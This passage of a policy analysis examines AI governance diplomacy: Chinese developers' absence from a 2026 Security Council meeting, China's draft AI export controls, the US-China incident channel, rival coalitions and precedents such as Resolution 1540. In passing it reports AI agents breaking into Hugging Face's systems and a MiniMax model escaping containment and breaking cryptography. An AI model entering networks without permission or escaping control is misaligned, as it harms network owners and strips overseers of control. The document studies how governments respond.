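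A speech would probably not reassure anyone either. Suppose a DeepSeek executive had told the Council that the company would stop developing a model if it became too dangerous. Neither OpenAI nor the US government would have had a way to check. Competitors will probably give such promises little weight, whichever country they come from, until American and Chinese organisations let each other examine unreleased models.

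### Objections to inviting them

#### China's government already speaks for them

China's ambassador can tell the Council whatever China's government wants to say, including about Chinese companies. On this view, a speech by a DeepSeek executive would be a second speech for China, when most UN members do not have a seat on the Council.

Governments and companies do not always want the same things. A Council member that had listened only to Michael Kratsios of the White House in September would have had a poor idea of what Altman and Amodei wanted. China's speakers had not named any Chinese developer at the first three meetings, so an executive from one could at least have told members what that company had found in its safety tests.

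#### They could say only what the state allows

A more serious problem is that a Chinese executive who backed Amodei's proposed slowdown at the UN would have publicly contradicted the government their company depends on.

American companies depend on their government too, as Anthropic learned in June when it had to take its models offline. Yet three months later, Amodei openly disagreed with Kratsios at the Council. A Chinese executive would be very unlikely to do the same with Fu Cong, China's ambassador.

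Zeng Yi, the only Chinese briefer so far, went somewhat further than his government when he proposed a Council working group on AI. This suggests that a Chinese speaker can bring a new idea to the Council where policy is not yet fixed. It is only modest evidence of what a company could do, because Zeng is an academic and nothing he said contradicted Chinese policy.

Even a speech that officials had approved line by line could be informative. If DeepSeek told the Council that it would report serious incidents to foreign governments, other members could reasonably infer that Beijing was at least willing to consider it. Diplomats often test proposals through people who don't formally represent their government, because the government can disown an executive's suggestion more easily than an ambassador's.

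#### A speech binds nobody

The objection that briefings achieve little applies equally to ambassadors' speeches and to everything the American companies told the Council, so it gives no reason to prefer OpenAI to DeepSeek as a briefer. It does weaken the claim that the Council lost a great deal in September when no Chinese developer spoke, since the Council apparently acted on none of the proposals it heard.

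#### Companies would shape the rules that govern them

Clark himself raised this problem in 2023, when he told the Council that governments that did not invest in testing AI risked "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The warning was unusual for a co-founder of an AI company, and it applies to Anthropic as much as to other AI companies.

Companies have become more prominent since then. One of the two outside speakers came from a company in both 2023 and 2024. Neither did in 2025, but three of the four did in 2026. Their proposals, such as Anthropic's testing standards and Hugging Face's open models, often suited their businesses.

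Adding DeepSeek or Moonshot would probably make the briefers' bias toward industry a little better in some ways and a little worse in others. A company that gives away its weights and a company that sells access to a closed model have opposite interests in many rules, so each has a reason to point out when the other is asking for an advantage. Delangue already did some of this in September. But all developers want to avoid expensive duties and legal liability, and a fourth executive would not make that view any less common among the briefers. Inviting more independent scientists, or people whom AI had harmed, would do more to correct the bias.

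Guterres told the Council in November that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, as it had reached manufacturers in aviation and medicine, Xinhua reported. Regulators in those fields regularly hear from companies, but an aviation authority can also demand test data from Boeing and ground its aircraft. The Council has no independent way to check what a briefer says about a model, and this creates a greater risk of capture than letting companies speak does.

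The case for including Chinese developers is much stronger for technical work than for formal briefings. Governments need to know whether a reporting rule can work for open-weight models, and whom to call at DeepSeek when someone misuses one of its models. A closed discussion among engineers and officials would serve both needs better than a public speech, and give companies less opportunity for general advocacy.

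### Reading the absence in September 2026

The absence of DeepSeek and Moonshot is weak evidence of China's views on AI safety, because it has at least four ordinary explanations that outsiders would struggle to tell apart.

The Chinese government may have told the companies not to go. This would fit with reports from 2025 that authorities were advising AI entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. But the state-owned *Global Times* was still presenting the invitations as good news on the evening of the meeting, which makes a firm decision well in advance less likely, though a late one remains possible.

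The companies may have declined for their own reasons. DeepSeek rarely appears in public, and its founder reportedly declined to attend the Paris summit in 2025. Appearing beside Altman would also have been awkward after the American advisory on distillation earlier that month.

France announced the meeting at short notice, so visas or timing may have kept Chinese executives from attending. But travel can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei and Delangue spoke by video link, and a Chinese executive could presumably have done the same.

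Finally, the French may have changed the programme. Security Council meetings have lost expected speakers before. On 2 July 2023, about two weeks before the first AI meeting, Security Council Report expected briefings from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the Chinese investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By the eve of the meeting, it listed Clark and Zeng instead. Lee also founded 01.AI, one of the three Chinese start-ups that later signed the Seoul commitments, so a Chinese developer was nearly represented at the first meeting. The change does not show that Britain wanted to keep Google out or that China had silenced Lee.

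The 2026 reports support even less, because the account of the invitations comes from Reuters' unnamed sources. A statement from France or one of the companies could settle the matter. Without one, the best evidence would come from further meetings. If several presidencies publicly invited Chinese developers, gave them months of notice and let them speak by video, and none ever accepted, state instruction or a settled company policy would become a much more likely explanation than bad timing.

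### What China's draft export controls would restrict

China's government can limit what developers share more directly through export controls than by keeping them away from meetings. On 16 October 2026, three weeks after the Council met, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports.

The draft adds 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would prohibit the export of 14 of them and restrict the export of the other 26. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure.

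EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that the ministries distinguish between transferring a technology and giving access to a service. Foreign customers could therefore often still use a model that stays on a Chinese company's servers.

Beijing describes the revision as routine management of technology trade and says it is not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Wendy Cutler, a trade policy expert quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said it showed how fragile the trade truce between China and the United States was. The public had until 15 November to comment before the ministries produced a final version, but companies had to start registering some transfers immediately,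 even for exports already under way. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out that in most cases an export control is not a ban.

How much this would restrict a developer depends on what it wants to share:

- A general speech to the Security Council transfers no technology, so the draft would hardly affect it.
- Foreign researchers could probably still test a model through an online service. This is enough to find out whether the model will help with a cyberattack, but it doesn't let them examine the weights or see how the company trained it.
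- Giving a foreign institute an unreleased model for closer study might require a licence, and for some models the answer would be no.
- Incident reports are harder to classify. A short notice that an agent escaped from a test would probably be harmless, but a full technical file might describe how the agent works. If the agent served a Chinese ministry or power grid, the file could come close to the prohibited category.

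A general speech is thus the easiest thing for a Chinese developer to provide, and it is all the Council has ever asked of a company. Beijing would have the most control over the information that foreign governments would find most useful. Officials could use that control to delay or refuse requests, or they could make sharing easier than it is now by approving a standard form of incident report in advance.

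The controls could also affect the supply of open-weight models. Gioino reported in August that, according to Bresnick, there was talk in Beijing of keeping the most advanced models from foreign users. The October draft does not go that far, since it exempts technology already public through open-source releases, but an unreleased model is not yet public. If officials decided that a new model was too valuable or too dangerous to release, DoorDash and Airbnb could keep using the old version but would not get the next one. Officials could also use this power to stop the release of a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks, which would be more reliable than any voluntary promise by its developer to the Security Council.

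## Agreements outside the UN and the limits of universal forums

The week that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of it without anyone else's consent. Other governments have formed smaller groups for similar reasons. These arrangements are usually quicker to negotiate than a UN text, but so far they are about as vague, and they leave out most of the countries that a serious incident could affect.

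### The US-China channel

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came mainly from the White House and State Department offices that handle technology. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not announce a second round.

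*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the Geneva meeting as stalled and recommends that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts. It proposes limiting the talks to exchanging good practice on shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks, AI help with weapons and unreliable systems. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. These limits would probably make the talks easier to sustain, but they would leave out the release of open weights, which is how many foreign companies get Chinese models.

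Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's ambassador welcomed the agreement at the Security Council a month later. Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing. The agreement did not cover AI that interprets warning data or recommends targets, although a leader with ten minutes to decide might rely heavily on both.

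#### The September 2026 arrangement

Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026, as Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first such dialogue under Trump, though not the first ever. Trade officials already met regularly, so their consultations were a convenient place to start, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt talks about AI safety.

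The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit announced that the United States and China had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's version is almost identical, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the State Council kept the term AI. China's version also scheduled the next exchange "in November", while the White House wrote "by November".

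Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would be a high threshold. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own country's models.

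In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed four matters to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November.

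The incidents of 2026 show why the definition matters. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could have treated the matter as domestic because both companies were American. But Hugging Face hosts many Chinese models, and their developers might reasonably have wanted to know whether the agents had tampered with them. Beijing could likewise have treated the escape of MiniMax's M4 model as domestic. M4 also broke cryptographic schemes that other countries may use, but a channel for "incidents" might not cover this because it is a discovery about what a model can do.

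#### No duties for companies

Neither government's published wording gives AI companies any duties. A government can only pass on what it knows, so the channel between Washington and Beijing depends on domestic rules that require developers to report incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but even a prompt report would not automatically reach the channel. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025, but a model misbehaving inside a laboratory may not count as one.

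Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could build trust and a framework first. A state cannot sign a treaty, but California's reporting rules could shape what American companies disclose, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

In a November opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. For open-weight models, such requirements would be more useful than an alert after release. They would also be harder to agree on, since both governments would have to impose duties on companies they regard as national assets.

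#### After the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

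Bessent's wording varied within a single interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a republished Reuters report, he refers to "any military decisions" and, much more narrowly, to major military operations. A drone that chooses one soldier as its target makes a military decision, for example, but few commanders would call the strike a major operation.

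China's official account does not mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described but much less specific. Until Beijing confirms the military promise or the two governments publish a text, Bessent's account is weaker evidence of an agreement than the Lima statement.

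Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a session of the AI dialogue or any use of the incident channel. Five days after the summit, a photo caption with Abiri's article still listed the next dialogue for November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December.

A working channel can also fail in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials in both countries evidently see the problem, since the September summit produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). With AI, a government might mistake an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche raised this risk in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as EconoTimes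 reported, and compared the channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow.

One of those contacts, a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, is a useful model. It required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The requirement was narrow, but officials could recognise such an incident without first negotiating what it was. An equivalent rule for AI might cover any agent that enters another country's government, military or infrastructure networks without permission. That would miss many dangerous incidents, but it would be much clearer than a promise to report serious ones.

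### Coalitions led by Washington and Beijing

In June 2026, three months before the Council meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged a smaller group of governments to cooperate on AI under American leadership. They made the proposal at a private lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such an alliance, according to Deep News' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind Chiefs Advocate for US-Led AI Governance Alliance*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussion.

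Amodei wanted the group to work on access to frontier models and on risks from cyberattacks, biological terrorism and intelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial expert analysis. No decision to create an alliance appears in the account of the lunch.

Days earlier, American export controls had led Anthropic to restrict its newest models, illustrating a weakness of depending on one country. Allies that gave up some independence for access to American AI would therefore need assurances that the United States would not suddenly cut them off.

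Chinese developers seem to have had no part in the lunch, which is unsurprising at a G7 event. The AI blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists reported attendees from American, Canadian, European, Japanese and Indian companies, but none from China. A group with these members could probably agree on testing methods more easily than the Security Council, and it would include the three strongest developers. But its standards would not cover Chinese open-weight models, which people in every G7 country could download.

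In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and others launched a network of AI safety institutes, whose staff have since run joint tests of models. China was not a founding member. This work attracts less attention than a summit, but it lets engineers discover, for example, that two institutes get different results from the same test.

The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, saw three levels of AI diplomacy during the General Assembly's opening weeks in 2026: the US-China arrangement, the UN's universal processes, and coalitions of like-minded states. These coalitions can act without their opponents, so they often leave out the states whose cooperation matters most.

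#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. China offered Shanghai as a provisional headquarters and wants the organisation to help countries coordinate their development plans, rules and technical standards, and to give developing countries more access to AI.

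The extent of its support is hard to measure. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the global South, at the same conference a year later. These nations may be potential members, but a government can sign a partnership with China without joining a new international body.

For a country without large AI companies, Beijing's offer may be more attractive than a G7 alliance. It includes training and models that engineers can run locally, and it does not require a choice between security partners, whereas an American-led group might. The organisation would also give Beijing more influence over standards, since the country that pays for a headquarters and supplies much of the staff usually has some say in the agenda. Its usefulness for safety would depend on whether China let other members examine Chinese models, and the published aims include no commitment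 to this.

### What universal forums lack

Vetoes and consensus rules explain much of the UN's weakness on AI, but removing them would not give the UN inspectors, engineers or authority over companies. Even a treaty that every government supported would have some of these problems.

#### Checking and enforcement

No UN body can inspect an AI company or demand its test results, mainly for political reasons. In 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to accept inspectors who could search for and destroy its chemical and biological weapons, so the Charter allows intrusive checks. But Iraq had just lost a war, and no permanent member was protecting it. The countries with the most advanced AI can veto any resolution that would let inspectors into their laboratories.

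A veto can also end monitoring that already exists. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then created their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence without Russia's consent, but it lacks the Council's authority, and governments friendly to North Korea can dismiss it as partisan. The Chinese government would raise the same objection to AI evaluators appointed by a coalition.

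Universal forums also depend on each state to impose duties on companies, which requires a law, a regulator and staff who can check compliance. Some governments could do this within a year or two. Others have no large AI developers and little reason to hire such staff, although criminals could still run a downloaded model on their territory.

#### Time and technical staff

Ten months separate the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, from the second. If AI agents keep improving at the rate the UN's scientific panel reported, the length of the software tasks they can handle will grow roughly three- to sixfold between the two meetings. The expert group on autonomous weapons has until the end of 2028. Diplomats can meet more often in an emergency, but they still have to consult their capitals and agree on a text.

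Scientists can work faster, as the panel did when it published its brief on the Hugging Face intrusion ten weeks after the intrusion ended. Governments' use of such work is the problem, because the Security Council has no regular procedure for it. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a study by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, identifies the lack of structured access to technical expertise as one of five gaps in the Council's practice.

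The other gaps the study identifies are more specific to the Council. Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular conflicts. They lack good ways to establish who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. They have not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to peace under Article 39 of the Charter, a finding that allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorize force. The Council has also fallen behind other parts of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

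Responsibility is probably the hardest of these. The Council normally deals with a state or an armed group whose actions Council members can identify. With an AI agent, members might have to decide whether responsibility lies with the developer that trained it, the person who gave it a task, the company whose servers it used or the government that did not regulate them.

#### Which body should decide

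Disputes over jurisdiction give reluctant governments an easy way to delay. In 2025, for example, Russia wanted to leave cyberattacks to the Global Mechanism and weapons to the expert group in Geneva. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they would leave no forum dealing with the whole problem.

The joint statement by Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025 avoided this dispute. The four countries promised to "remain seized of" AI's implications for the Council's mandate, meaning that they would keep the subject under consideration. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that they did not directly take a position on AI governance. She sees this ambiguity as an opening for members who want to monitor AI without fighting over jurisdiction. But the statement also doesn't require members who think AI belongs in other forums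 to concede anything.

### Testing a resolution on AI incidents

Incident reporting is a good test of what the Council could adopt, because the United States and China already accept the idea in their dealings with each other. Suppose France proposed a short resolution under which every state would name a contact for AI incidents. If an AI system developed in one country broke into important networks in another, the first government would warn the second once it found out. The Secretary-General would keep the list of contacts and publish a yearly summary. The resolution would not authorize anyone to inspect companies, license models or pause their development.

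The table gives the likely votes on two versions, one in which the Council "encourages" states to do these things and one in which it "decides" that they must. The votes are judgments based on what each permanent member has said in the Council or elsewhere.

| Permanent member | Relevant position | If voluntary | If binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Wants common rules within the UN | Yes | Yes |
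| United Kingdom | Wants transparent companies and one set of safety standards | Yes | Probably yes |
| China | Supports a UN role and has accepted a channel with Washington | Yes or abstain | Abstain or no |
| Russia | Prefers other forums and national control | Abstain or no | No |
| United States | Accepts dialogue but rejects global governance | Abstain or no | No |

The voluntary version could probably get nine votes. If France, Britain and China voted in favour, the sponsors would need six of the ten elected members. Denmark and Greece had signed the joint statement, while Pakistan and Panama had asked for stronger oversight or warned about military AI in 2025. If those four voted in favour, France would need two of the remaining six, or three if China abstained. France would have to move quickly, because Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave the Council at the end of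 2026.

The main obstacle to the resolution is the veto. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Stan reports that the Trump administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. American officials could still distinguish between regulating AI and warning another country about a break-in. But American companies were behind most of the publicly known cross-border incidents of 2026, so the United States would probably have had more to report than any other country. China could support the resolution without giving up much, at least until foreign governments began asking about Chinese models.

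France could try to win an American abstention by removing the Secretary-General's yearly summary and stating that the resolution creates no new institution. To address Russia's concerns, it might add that the Global Mechanism remains the main forum on cybersecurity and that each state decides what to disclose. With those changes the resolution might pass, but it would add little to the UN's existing directory of contacts for cyber incidents except a clearer expectation that governments should use the directory for AI.

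That expectation would still be of some use to third countries. The US-China channel gives Australia no right to a warning about a break-in like the one at its health statistics service, and it gives South Korea no right to help from Beijing after an attack that used a DeepSeek model. A binding resolution would at least require a warning in a case like Australia's. South Korea's case is harder because DeepSeek may have no records of an attack that used a downloaded copy of its model.

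#### What the Council could do without one

*Aware but Unwired* recommends adapting existing procedures, since the permanent members do not agree on creating a new AI body. The Council could hear regular briefings on AI, include it in reports on particular conflicts, and ask its sanctions experts to watch for the use of AI to evade sanctions. According to the paper, using AI in peacekeeping and conflict prevention would probably meet less resistance than regulating military AI.

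These steps would make members better informed, and a willing presidency could arrange the briefings almost immediately. They would not make AI developers change how they test or release models. The Council may also concentrate on helpful uses of AI because they are easier to agree on, and discuss the dangers that prompted the September meeting again without acting on them.

### What universal forums have achieved

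The case for universal forums does not depend on the Council adopting a strong resolution soon. The Center's study argues that repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and UN reports can gradually create customary international law. Such law binds states without a treaty if they consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

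Repeating a position may make it politically embarrassing to oppose, but the argument that repetition makes it legally binding is weaker for frontier AI. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that a long series of General Assembly resolutions condemning nuclear weapons had not established a customary ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Russia and the United States have openly rejected international control of AI, so speeches by other governments are unlikely to bind them.

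Shared language has been more useful as preparation for narrower agreements. In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly all states have joined, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed to a similar principle in Lima two years later. The paper may not have caused that agreement, but the United States had already made the commitment by the time Biden met Xi.

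Universal forums can also prepare a text that supporters later adopt by majority. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined. A majority could do the same with a treaty on AI incidents. China might eventually join, but until the United States did, the treaty would not cover the companies responsible for most of the known incidents.

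Smaller states benefit more immediately. A few rich countries heard from about a dozen executives at the G7 lunch, while delegations from more than 160 countries could say what they needed at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Including more countries makes some omissions less likely, though it does not guarantee a better policy. Diplomats from countries that import all their AI have more reason than officials in Washington or Beijing to ask who will warn them about a dangerous model.

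#### Resolution 1540

The Security Council has passed binding rules on a technical danger before. On 28 April 2004, all 15 members voted for Resolution 1540, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It required states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain these weapons. States also had to protect dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports.

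Several conditions made this possible. The attacks of September 2001 had made terrorism an urgent concern for all five permanent members. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan publicly admitted passing on nuclear technology, which showed that a private network could spread it across several countries. Existing treaties described most of the weapons, so the Council did not have to start by defining them. The resolution also put no new limits on the permanent members' nuclear arsenals.

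The sponsors also made concessions. The permanent members negotiated among themselves for months, and China got a reference to intercepting ships removed. Pakistan, then an elected member, worried that the Council was legislating for the world without a treaty. The sponsors assured Pakistan that the resolution would not apply to past conduct, and Pakistan voted in favour.

The results have been useful but uneven. More than 180 states have sent at least one report on their laws and controls to a committee of Council members, which has a small group of experts. A report may describe a good law that officials rarely enforce. The committee helps match states that need assistance with others that can provide it, but it cannot inspect laboratories and does not punish states for poor laws.

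Frontier AI meets fewer of these conditions. A resolution on it would restrict leading companies in the permanent members' own countries rather than smugglers and terrorists. No treaty defines which AI capabilities are too dangerous to release, and the same capability can help both a doctor and a weapons maker. The summer's incidents, though alarming, did far less damage than the attacks that preceded Resolution 1540.

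The closest equivalent would therefore be a narrow rule against AI that helps terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540 may provide a starting point, because it covers technology that is on national control lists and could be used to design or produce these weapons. A government could add certain model weights to its list and explain its controls to the resolution's committee. Countries would probably disagree about which models to list, but they could share methods for testing them without first agreeing on how to govern AI more broadly.

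#### A faster precedent

Governments can reach universal agreements on incidents within months. After the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, they negotiated a convention on early notification at the International Atomic Energy Agency that summer and opened it for signature on 26 September. It came into force a month later. If an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border, the convention requires the state responsible to notify the countries that might be affected, directly or through the agency, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident.

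The Soviet Union, China and the United States all signed in 1986. They already had an agency with technical staff, a fairly clear list of facilities to cover and an undeniable disaster. Secrecy had also become less useful, since workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation before the Soviet government announced the accident.

AI incidents are easier to hide than nuclear accidents. An agent may enter a foreign network without the network's owner noticing, or leave traces that investigators cannot connect to a particular model. Governments could copy much of the 1986 convention, including its list of what a warning must contain, but they would depend more on developers to report what happened and on outside investigators to check those reports.
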